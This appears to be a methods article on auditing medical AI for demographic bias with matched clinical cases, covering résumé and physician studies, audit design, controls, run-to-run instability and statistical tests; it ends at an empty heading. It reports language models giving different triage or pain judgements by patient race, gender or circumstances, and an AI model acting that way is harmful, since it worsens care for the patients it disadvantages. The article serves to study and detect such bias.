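# Demographic bias audits of medical AI with matched clinical cases: methods, findings and limits

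## The tools, the concern about bias, and where matched cases come from

A matched-case audit tests an AI system for demographic bias. The auditor gives the system the same clinical case several times, changing only the patient's stated race, gender or social circumstances, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a 55-year-old man with chest pain gets an urgent referral when he is described as White and a routine one when he is described as Black. The medical facts can't explain the difference, though randomness in the system's output might. The method is much older than these AI systems. Social scientists first used it to test employers, and medical researchers then used it to test physicians.

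Most of the systems now being audited are language models. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions in ordinary prose. Young and Matthews (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that language models are going into tools for documentation, triage and decision support. Triage tools suggest how soon a patient who arrives at an emergency department should see a doctor. Clinical decision tools recommend urgency, tests, a diagnosis or treatment for a patient.

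An AI evaluator scores clinical answers, notes or conversations, or the people who produced them, but doesn't advise on patients. In OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, which tests how well models answer health questions, a language model grades each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. Bias in a decision tool can change a patient's care directly, while bias in an evaluator acts indirectly, by changing which models look safe or which clinicians get good marks.

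### Why researchers expect bias

Pain treatment is among the best-documented examples of inequality in human care. In the American research that Young and Matthews review, racial and ethnic minority patients receive less treatment than non-Hispanic White patients for post-operative, chronic and cancer pain, and for pain in emergency departments. One experiment in that research suggests a mechanism, since half of the White trainee doctors accepted false statements about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave lower ratings to a Black patient's pain. The evidence on sex is less consistent, but in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and the women waited longer.

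It is harder to tell how much of this comes from clinicians' bias. Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, a research body that advises it, to assess racial differences in care that access and insurance do not explain. According to CommonWealth Magazine's *What to do about racial disparities in medicine*, the Institute confirmed in its 2002 report that gaps exist even between patients with similar education and insurance, but wrote only that bias among providers "may contribute" to them. The psychiatrist Sally Satel accepted that the gaps were real but argued that they "cannot be convincingly traced to bias against minority patients". Patients also differ in how ill they are, what treatment they want and which hospital they reach, and medical records capture these differences poorly.

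The concern about language models does not depend on settling that dispute. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models learn from text written by people, which often carries bias. If that text describes weaker treatment for Black patients, a model trained on it may reproduce the pattern, whatever its cause. Young and Matthews add that one model could bring the same disparity to every patient it is used on, without the variation between clinicians that helps people notice one clinician's bias.

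*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an older, widely used algorithm that gave equally sick Black patients lower risk scores than White patients. Most early studies of language models also found bias. Omar and colleagues counted 22 out of 24 that found some demographic bias, but warned that journals publish null results less often.

### From job applications to physicians

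Economists who study hiring faced the same problem as researchers working from medical records. Employers see more of an applicant than any survey records, so a racial gap in survey data may reflect something the employer saw and the researcher did not. One way to address this was to train pairs of people, one from a minority and one White, and send both to apply for the same job.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe the weaknesses of these paired tests. Even when researchers match two testers on height, dialect and hairstyle, employers may notice other differences between them. The testers also know the purpose of the study, which can affect how they behave in the interview. Because the method is expensive, researchers can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result.

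Paper applications avoid most of this. Researchers in Britain were using them by 1970, and Bertrand and Mullainathan later used them on a large scale in Boston and Chicago. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements. A typical advertisement got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one résumé and a distinctively White name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but which many people did not read as Black.

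Résumés with White names received one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with Black names one for about every 15. The names were assigned at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. Better qualifications did not close it, because a stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for White names and by less for Black names.

Economists still use the design. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they had sent to employers across the United States in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men.

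The medical counterpart of the résumé is the vignette, a short written clinical case used as a test item. Researchers vary the patient's demographic details, keep the clinical facts the same, and ask physicians what they would do. Some replace part of the text with film, as in the most famous of these studies, published five years before Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

### The 1999 chest-pain study

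Several studies of patient data had found that Black patients and women with heart disease were less likely than White patients and men to undergo cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. Those studies could not separate the effect of physicians' judgement from the effects of patients' finances, illness or preferences. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) investigated whether physicians' decisions contributed to the gap.

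The researchers built 144 versions of a patient with chest pain by combining six factors: race (Black or White), sex, age (55 or 70), coronary risk (low or high), three types of pain and three results of an exercise stress test. Eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age, read the same scripts. They wore identical gowns and made the same hand movements, and the camera was always in the same position. Patients of the same age also had the same insurance and occupation.

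The participants were 720 primary care physicians attending two national meetings, where the researchers had set up computers in the exhibit hall. Each physician watched one randomly selected version of the film. The researchers described the project as a study of clinical decision making and did not mention race or sex. After the film, the physician estimated the probability of coronary disease, saw the stress-test result, estimated the probability again and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterisation. Five physicians watched each of the 144 versions, so 180 physicians saw each of the four combinations of patient race and sex.

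Physicians referred 90.6% of the White patients and 84.7% of the Black patients. The rates for men and women happened to be the same, at 90.6% and 84.7%. A belief that Black patients or women were less likely to be ill does not explain these gaps. When the physicians decided whether to refer, their average estimates of the likelihood of disease differed by less than two percentage points between the races and between the sexes, and the gaps remained after Schulman and colleagues adjusted for those estimates.

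No study of medical records could supply this evidence, because the patients in the films had the same history and insurance. The evidence still has limits. The physicians were volunteers at a conference, making decisions about a patient on a screen. Only two actresses played the Black women, one at each age, so one actress's manner could be mistaken for an effect of race and sex. Schulman and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and asked the physicians to rate each patient's personality. Adjusting for the ratings did not change the main results, which makes an actress's manner a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

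### How 0.6 became "40% less likely"

Schulman and colleagues reported, as their main result, an odds ratio for referral of 0.6 for Black patients compared with White patients, and 0.6 for women compared with men. Reporters misread this as meaning that physicians were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women, but the 40% reduction was in the odds of referral, not the probability.

The odds of referral are the share of patients whom physicians referred divided by the share whom they did not. The odds are 84.7 / 15.3, or about 5.5, for Black patients and 90.6 / 9.4, or about 9.6, for White patients. The ratio of these odds is 0.57, which rounds to the published 0.6. But "less likely" refers to probabilities, and their ratio, called the risk ratio, is 84.7 / 90.6, or 0.93, which means physicians were 7% less likely to refer a Black patient than a White patient.

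Odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, below about 10% of cases, and differ more as it becomes common. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) explain the difference in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, with this study as one of their examples. Physicians in the study referred almost nine patients in ten, so the outcome was very common. Knol and colleagues also looked at 24 clinical trials from 2008 that gave an odds ratio for their main outcome, and none warned readers not to read it as a risk ratio.

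The 7% figure also needs care, because the gap looks larger when measured by patients who were not referred. That rate was 15.3% for Black patients against 9.4%, so a Black patient was about 1.6 times as likely to go without a referral. Both comparisons are correct, which is a good reason to print the two rates beside any ratio.

In July 1999 the same journal published a reply by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, which Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarises. Besides objecting to the odds ratio, they argued that the headline compared the wrong groups. Referral rates were 91% for White men, White women and Black men alike, and 78% for Black women. The averages in the original paper imply nearly the same figure for Black women. If the other three groups were each referred at 90.6%, the rate for Black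 women must have been 78.8% to give the Black average of 84.7%. The whole gap therefore came from one group of 180 patients. Averaging by race halved the gap and made it appear to affect Black men too, while averaging by sex halved it and made it appear to affect White women.

| Measure (unadjusted) | Black patients compared with White patients | Black women compared with the other three groups |
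|---|---|---|
| Referral rates | 84.7% and 90.6% | 78.8% and 90.6% |
| Difference | 5.9 points | 11.8 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Odds ratio | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Schulman and colleagues published odds ratios of 1.0 for Black men, 1.0 for White women and 0.4 for Black women, each compared with White men. Yet they concluded that race and sex "independently influence" how physicians manage chest pain, which a reader would take to include Black men and White women. The results don't establish that those two groups faced no bias either, because the confidence intervals for both ran from 0.5 to 2.1, which allows for a sizeable gap in either direction. The test for an effect specific to Black women also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06).

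The third objection was that calling the lower rate a harm assumes catheterisation was the right choice for these patients. California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, a press digest of February 1999, quotes Schulman as saying that "all of the patients should have been referred", but Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch called the assumption unfounded. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement. Random assignment shows that the patient's identity changed the decision, but clinicians have to judge separately which decision was better.

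By July the misread figure had spread widely. California Healthline reported that the White House had held meetings on the study and that there was talk of congressional hearings. Schulman and colleagues conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The journal's editors also took responsibility, writing that "the evidence of racism and sexism in this study was overstated". The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists answered that the difference for Black women mattered however anyone reported it. A gap of nearly 12 percentage points between patients with identical histories is indeed large, though far below 40%.

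Researchers who audit AI knowingly build on these earlier experiments with people. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the catheterisation study as one of their reasons for testing clinical AI, noting that others later contested it, and Young and Matthews trace their use of patients' names to the résumé experiments. Schulman and colleagues needed 720 physicians because a physician who saw the same script from a Black woman and then from a White man would have guessed the purpose. A language model can answer every version of a case with no memory of the previous one, so the auditor can compare answers from a single model and repeat the exercise thousands of times. Repetition also shows that the same model may answer the identical case differently on a second run. Schulman and colleagues could not measure this kind of variation because they had only one decision from each physician.

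## How a matched-case audit is built

Suppose a hospital wants to find out whether its triage tool treats Black and White patients alike. The tool is a language model that reads a short note and returns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, the scale most American emergency departments use. Level 1 means that the patient needs life-saving treatment at once, and level 5 means that the patient can wait. The auditor starts with one invented case:

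> A 55-year-old smoker has had pressure in the chest on and off since last night, and it is worse on the stairs. Heart rate is 92, blood pressure is 148/86, and oxygen saturation is 97%. There is no electrocardiogram yet.

### Fixing the clinical text

The auditor can take cases from hospital records or write them. Either way, the symptoms, measurements and history have to stay the same in every version, which takes care. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka used automatic rules to alter 1,129 questions from American medical licensing exams, each containing a phrase such as "45-year-old". They made three variants of each question, changing the gender in one, the race in another and the age in the third. The age rule adds 20 years to any patient under 18 but doesn't change the illness, so an adult can end up with a typical childhood illness. Ahmed and Sadka reported that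 every variant kept its correct answer, but this check only confirmed that the answer key still gave the same option, not that the option was still clinically right. When they checked by hand, more than 95% of the altered questions had kept their meaning and their right answer.

Some cases stop making sense when the patient's gender is swapped. For *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit separate from their study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews (2026) built cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. They excluded 4,577 obstetric visits, and later left another 22 cases unpaired because the complaint involved pregnancy, the testicles, the prostate, the ovaries or the cervix. A tool that changes its answer when a man has an ovarian complaint may be right to do so, because the case contradicts itself. Chest pain cases can stay in, since both men and women have chest pain, but the auditor still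 needs to read the rest of the note. An oral contraceptive in the medication list would make the male version just as odd.

### Inserting the identifier

The auditor now adds the line "Patient: White man, private insurance, full English" to the chest-pain note. For the Black version, the auditor changes only "White" to "Black". Every version keeps the same slots because a language model's output can depend on the length or form of a sentence as well as its meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues first added "with limited English proficiency" to some versions and said nothing about language in the others. They corrected this by giving every version a language slot, which reads either "full English" or "limited English".

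Versions of a case with the same grammar can still differ in length. "Native American" is two words and "Black" is one, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report the length of each version. An auditor can suggest race through a name or dialect instead of stating it, but this raises other problems.

### Choosing the reference version

Many audits compare every identity with a White man. The comparison is easy to interpret, but any quirk of the reference version affects all the results. Young and Matthews's pain audit used two names for the White man, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and one model rated Baker's pain the lowest of all sixteen names. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average rating for the other seven identities was 0.13 points higher than Baker's but differed from Walsh's by only 0.01.

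Alternatively, an audit can compare each case with a reference version that has no identifier. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran children's emergency cases through models unchanged, then again with a single added line about the patient's race, insurance, housing or other circumstances. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its triage level in 19.0% of cases when the line said the patient was Black. It also changed its level in 15.9% of cases when the line said "White", so the 19.0% figure alone does not show a large effect of race.

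The housing results show that the direction of a change matters too. "Stable housing" and homelessness changed almost the same share of answers (18.8% and 18.2%), but stable housing nearly always made the answer less urgent, while homelessness usually made it more urgent. An audit with a no-identifier reference should therefore also compare the groups with each other. For the chest-pain case, the auditor uses the White man as the reference and keeps a version without race or gender as a control.

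### Getting answers that can be scored

The triage level is a convenient output to compare because it is a single number, and yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, are also easy to compare. Free text is harder to compare. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and compared the explanations that a model gave for its diagnoses. They used a program to score how similar the explanations were in meaning, with scores near 1 for texts that mean the same. The original and gender-swapped versions averaged 0.84. Such a score shows that two explanations differ, but not whether either patient would get better care. To learn more, Ghosh and colleagues had to read pairs with low scores and sort the differences by hand, for instance into changes of emphasis and changes in the tests or treatments mentioned.

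The auditor then runs every version in a fresh conversation, with the same instructions and settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the versions in random order, because a company can update a hosted model without notice. If all the versions with White patients ran before an update and all those with Black patients ran after it, any change in the model's answers caused by the update would look like an effect of race.

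Bellibatlu and colleagues mistakenly used inconsistent instructions in part of their pilot study. When the model declined a request to prescribe for the reference patient, they sent the request again with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic, but they kept the original wording for the other versions. They had to discard two of the results that looked most like bias, because the change in wording could have caused the difference.

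Finally, the auditor pairs each answer with the reference answer to the same case. If an answer is missing, the auditor loses that pair, so it is worth checking whether answers are missing more often for one group. Young and Matthews checked this in the pain audit, where 70 of 58,080 responses were unusable, and found no sign that identity affected whether a response was usable.

### Flip rate and signed difference

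Suppose the auditor has run *n* cases. Call the level for the White version of each case *a* and the level for the Black version *b*. Two numbers summarise the pairs:

**Flip rate** = (number of pairs in which *b* ≠ *a*) / *n*

**Signed difference** = (sum of *b* − *a* over all pairs) / *n*

The flip rate counts changes in either direction, while opposite changes cancel in the signed difference. On this scale a higher level is less urgent, so a positive signed difference means the tool makes Black patients wait longer. The table gives invented results for two tools on ten cases, with the chest-pain case first.

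| Case | Tool A: White | Tool A: Black | *b* − *a* | Tool B: White | Tool B: Black | *b* − *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
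| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Tool A changes its answer in six pairs, three in each direction, so its flip rate is 60% and its signed difference is zero. Tool B changes its answer in only three pairs, but each time the Black patient gets the less urgent level, so its flip rate is 30% and its signed difference is +0.3 levels. If the pattern holds up over more cases, only Tool B puts Black patients at a disadvantage overall, even though Tool A looks worse by flip rate.

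Real models can also differ in this way, with the one that changes its answers much less often having the larger gap between women and men. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed the triage level in 43.8% of pairs for Nemotron-3-Super and 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. They also report the ratio of flips against women to flips against men. Calculating from that ratio, Nemotron gave the woman the less urgent level in about 21% of pairs and the man in about 23%, which nearly cancels. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%.

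The signed difference has the opposite weakness, because it can miss effects that cancel out. If a tool underrated women's chest pain and overrated their abdominal pain by the same amount, the average difference would be zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this with 300 cases. When a patient's identity raised the chance of an action by 10 percentage points in every case, a standard test for a signed difference detected the effect 94% of the time. When identity raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected an effect only 5% of the time, although the flip rate was almost the same. Reporting both the flip rate and the signed difference helps, as does breaking the signed difference down by type of complaint.

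### Combining race and gender

So far the chest-pain audit compares two men. Adding women gives four versions: White man, Black man, White woman and Black woman. A design that includes every combination in this way is a crossed design. It allows the auditor to ask whether race matters more for women than for men:

(Black woman − White woman) − (Black man − White man)

A result of zero means that race makes the same difference for women and men. In the 1999 catheterisation study, where the lower referral rate came entirely from Black women, the approximate referral rates give (78.8 − 90.6) − (90.6 − 90.6), or −11.8 percentage points. An audit that started from the White man and changed one attribute at a time would have tested the Black man and the White woman, found 90.6% for both, and missed the gap. Aljohani and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, as did Ahmed and Sadka, so neither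 study can rule out such a pattern.

Each two-valued attribute added to a crossed design doubles the number of versions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of Chinese language models, crossed sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, which produced 32 versions of each of 19 cases. With 25 runs per version, each model required 15,200 runs.

Testing only the few combinations that matter most takes less work. Bellibatlu and colleagues' pilot included a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Comparing her with a privately insured White man changes race, gender and insurance together, so auditors could not tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

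### Control versions

If the tool gives the Black man a less urgent level than the White man, the auditor still needs to know what else would have changed the answer. Control versions help to find out. In the chest-pain audit there are three:

- An identical repeat runs the White man's version again without any change. If the answer changes anyway, the cause is the tool's own randomness.
- An irrelevant attribute, such as "brown eyes", goes into the same line as the identifiers. It shows whether any personal detail would have the same effect.
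- The version with no identifier helps to locate the difference. If the tool gives level 2 to both the unidentified patient and the White man, and level 3 to the Black man, then mentioning that he is Black lowered his priority. If only the White man gets level 2, he is the one the tool treats differently.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran similar controls in their pilot, which compared six decisions on each of four cases. The answers for the Black woman on Medicaid differed from the reference in 6 of 24 comparisons, but an identical repeat also changed 5 of 24. An irrelevant eye colour changed 2, and an invented nationality, included to test whether unusual words disturb the model, changed 1. The pilot is far too small to measure any of these effects, and the reworded request affected some of the counts. But it shows that a flip rate can be mistaken for evidence of bias when there is no control.

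*Compared to What?* (2026) used 919 cases from medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, and merely rephrasing the case changed 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of gender could therefore be sensitivity to wording.

Controls can also reveal when a tool seems fair only because it ignores whatever the auditor adds. Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B for triage, and it changed its triage level in only 5.3% of cases when they added a line about the patient's circumstances. They then tested it with added medical facts that should affect urgency. The model chose a more urgent level every time they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, and in about 90% of cases when they added severe pain. Its low rate of change in the first test was therefore not due to overlooking the added line.

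### When the case spoils the test

An audit can find no difference between groups because the case already states the answer. In a pilot for their pain audit, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10", and asked four models to judge how severe the pain was. Two models returned the patient's number in every response, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. A model that copies the number from the note will give every patient the same score, even if it would score them differently when it had to judge the pain itself. Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a limb. The chest-pain note could have the same problem if it included the level a nurse had already chosen.

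A case with one obvious answer creates a similar problem, known as a ceiling effect. If the chest-pain note included an electrocardiogram with clear signs of a heart attack, the tool would probably rate every version as urgent, and the auditor would learn little about bias. Young and Matthews also used Q-Pain, a public set of pain cases in which the model decides whether to offer an opioid. They tested 17 configurations, each a model together with its settings. Nine offered an opioid to the White man in at least 95% of responses, so the rate for any other patient could be no more than five percentage points higher. In most configurations, the choice between a low and a high dose left more room for differences.

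Audits outside medicine suggest that differences are concentrated in unclear cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven models classified emergency calls. It found 34 differences of at least half a point, all in calls where the threat was ambiguous and none in calls about violence in progress. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), the average difference was 0.19 when the description of a student was vague and 0.07 when it included concrete measures of performance. The models blamed lack of effort more for immigrant students than for the comparison student when descriptions were vague, but judged immigrant students more kindly than the comparison student when given neutral figures.

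An audit needs clear cases as well as ambiguous ones, because ambiguous cases alone would exaggerate how often identity matters in ordinary work. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case for each of four kinds of decision. Reporting the results separately by difficulty lets readers see where a difference arises.

### Real records and written vignettes

Real records contain the mix of complaints and the untidy detail that a tool will have to process in use, but they also have gaps. The Boston records behind *EQUITRIAGE* contain no patient names, so Young and Matthews had to invent them. Their cases list the complaint, vital signs, history and medications, but leave out much of what a triage nurse notices, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks, so they describe the audit as a test of scoring from text and not of triage itself. They also chose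 similar numbers of cases from each urgency level where they could, and level 1 made up 16.8% of their sample compared with 5.9% of visits. Their flip rates are therefore not estimates of the rates among the hospital's actual patients.

Selection can also make a sample of real records less representative. Aljohani and colleagues used 352 fully documented visits from about 117,600. If identity has more effect when notes are vague, as the study of educational advice suggests, a sample of well-documented visits may understate the bias.

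With written vignettes, the auditor can control how ambiguous each case is and leave out details that conflict with an identity, but the quality of the cases depends on the writer. For the pain audit, Young and Matthews drafted six cases with the help of a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. A clinical expert wrote the Q-Pain cases and two physicians reviewed a selection, but in all 50 cases that Young and Matthews used, the expert recommended offering the opioid at the low dose. Q-Pain has also been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on it. Researchers usually score exam questions as right or wrong, so they don't notice when changing the patient's race moves a model from one wrong answer to another.

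The choice of cases can have a large effect on an audit's result. Aljohani and colleagues ran the same audit on their hospital records and on 245 vignettes in the style of a triage handbook. Adding a line about race or language changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers in 52.8% of comparisons on the hospital records and 26.3% on the vignettes. For their specially trained model, the figures were 4.6% and 3.5%. That model was much steadier on both sets, but an audit using only the vignettes would have found GPT-OSS-120B changing its answers half as often as it did on real records.

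## Telling an effect from random variation

Before attributing a difference between the White and Black versions of a case to race, the auditor needs to know how often the triage tool changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Repeating the prompt once can show that the answer varies, but two runs are too few to estimate how often.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "2" has a probability of 0.6 and "3" has 0.4, the patient will get level 2 in about six runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the same prompt produces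 the same answer every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes an experiment in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

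The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the auditor can't control. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the seed determines only the random choices the software makes in sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

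These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run put "have" ahead by 0.01 points. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge, so the problem is worst for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics exam varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

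Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, although in a separate speed test the fastest version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), this fix has begun to appear in the programs that companies use to serve models. Answers may still differ between types of chip, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses. For now, an auditor has to measure the variation, even at temperature 0.

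### Measuring the instability floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a system changes its answer when given an identical input, a rate they call the instability floor. They ran each of sixteen invented cases ten times with the same reference patient. Their main system, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, worked through each case in several steps and made six yes-or-no decisions. Pairing the ten runs of a case gave 45 comparisons for each decision, or 4,320 across all cases and decisions. The two answers differed in 374 of these comparisons, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 11.7%).

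The floor differed widely between decisions. It was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs such as opioids. The model had no criteria for when to advise caution, so some of its inconsistency may reflect a vague question. All the variation came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and the other 75 had the same result in all ten runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate floor for each decision.

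Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so size would not have predicted a model's floor. The models ran at their own default settings, which may explain part of the difference between them. At temperature 0, the floor fell to zero for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature 0.

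An auditor should use the same settings as the hospital, because an audit at temperature 0 can give the wrong answer about a tool that the hospital runs at a higher temperature. At temperature 0 the tool always gives its more likely answer. If the patient's race lowers the probability of an urgent level from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes every time. A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 never changes the answer, although the effect is twenty times larger.

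Taking a majority vote over five runs cut the main system's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, but voting also distorts the effect of identity. If the tool recommends an action in 20% of runs for one patient and 10% for another, a five-run vote recommends it about 6% and 1% of the time, which halves the gap. When the rates are near 50%, voting widens the gap instead. The auditor should average the runs unless the hospital's tool takes a vote.

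Comparing a model's flip rate with its floor, the rate at which its judgement changes on identical reruns, can change how the flip rate is interpreted. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) audited models that score call-centre staff. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its judgement in 5.41% of matched comparisons and 1.33% of identical reruns. DeepSeek-R1 changed its judgement in 10.88% of matched comparisons, twice as often, but most of that is ordinary instability, since it also changed its judgement in 9.00% of identical reruns. Subtracting the floor from DeepSeek-R1's flip rate leaves 1.9 points, but this difference is not a valid measure of the size of the bias.

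### Why a flip rate near the floor does not show fairness

To see why, turn the triage level into a yes-or-no decision by counting levels 1 and 2 as urgent. Let *p* be the probability that the tool gives the White version of a case an urgent level, and *q* the probability for the Black version. The auditor runs each version once. The answers differ if only the White patient gets an urgent level or if only the Black patient does, so:

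**Expected flip rate** = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

By the same reasoning, two runs of the White version differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is its floor. The floor of the Black version is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Their average is:

**Average floor** = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which equals (*q* − *p*)². This is the result that Bellibatlu and colleagues derived:

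**Expected flip rate = average floor + (*q* − *p*)²**

The effect of identity is *q* − *p*, but the flip rate exceeds the average floor by only the square of that difference, which is very small when the difference is small. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49, and the flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. For every 100 patients in each group, 10 more Black patients than White patients would get an urgent level, yet the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor.

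An auditor who measures the floor on the reference version alone may miss even that one-point difference. The White version's floor is 0.50, the same as the flip rate. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, the White version's floor would be 0.48 and the flip rate 0.46, so a biased tool would seem to change its answer less between patients than between reruns. A flip rate near or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a tool is fair.

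Large effects visibly raise the flip rate, with a 40-point effect adding 0.16. Because the formula squares the effect, a small excess over the floor can also correspond to a sizeable effect. If DeepSeek-R1's judgements were yes-or-no decisions and its 9.00% were the average floor of both versions, an excess of 1.88 percentage points would imply a typical effect of about 14 points, since 0.137² is 0.0188. But the direction of the effect would be unknown, and a small error in either rate would change the estimate considerably.

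The formula also assumes independent runs. Some auditors, including Young and Matthews in their pain audit, use the same random seed for both versions of a case, which can push the flip rate below the floor. Auditors should then compare the floor with pairs that used different seeds.

### Testing the direction of the changes

A test of direction is better at finding a consistent disadvantage. Suppose the auditor runs 200 cases once in each version, with these invented results:

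| | Black version: urgent | Black version: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **White version: urgent** | 95 | 21 |
| **White version: not urgent** | 9 | 75 |

The tool rates 116 White patients (58%) and 104 Black patients (52%) as urgent, a difference of six percentage points. The ratings disagree in 30 pairs, known as discordant pairs. In 21 of them only the White patient is rated urgent, and in 9 only the Black patient is.

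McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If race has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either patient, like the toss of a fair coin. This is true no matter how unstable the tool is, so the test doesn't require a measured floor. The probability of 9 or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 0.0214. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.043, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

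A split of 15 to 15 would give the same flip rate of 15%, but a p-value of 1. The 21 to 9 result is fragile, since reversing a single flip, to make the split 20 to 10, would raise the p-value to 0.099. An auditor who finds a 21 to 9 split has some evidence of a disadvantage for Black patients and a good reason to run more cases.

This version of the test, called the exact test, is cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At a threshold of 5%, the rate averaged only 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the triage example, it gives a p-value of 0.029. The auditor should choose the version before seeing the results,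 to avoid picking whichever gives the preferred answer.

### The smallest effect an audit can detect

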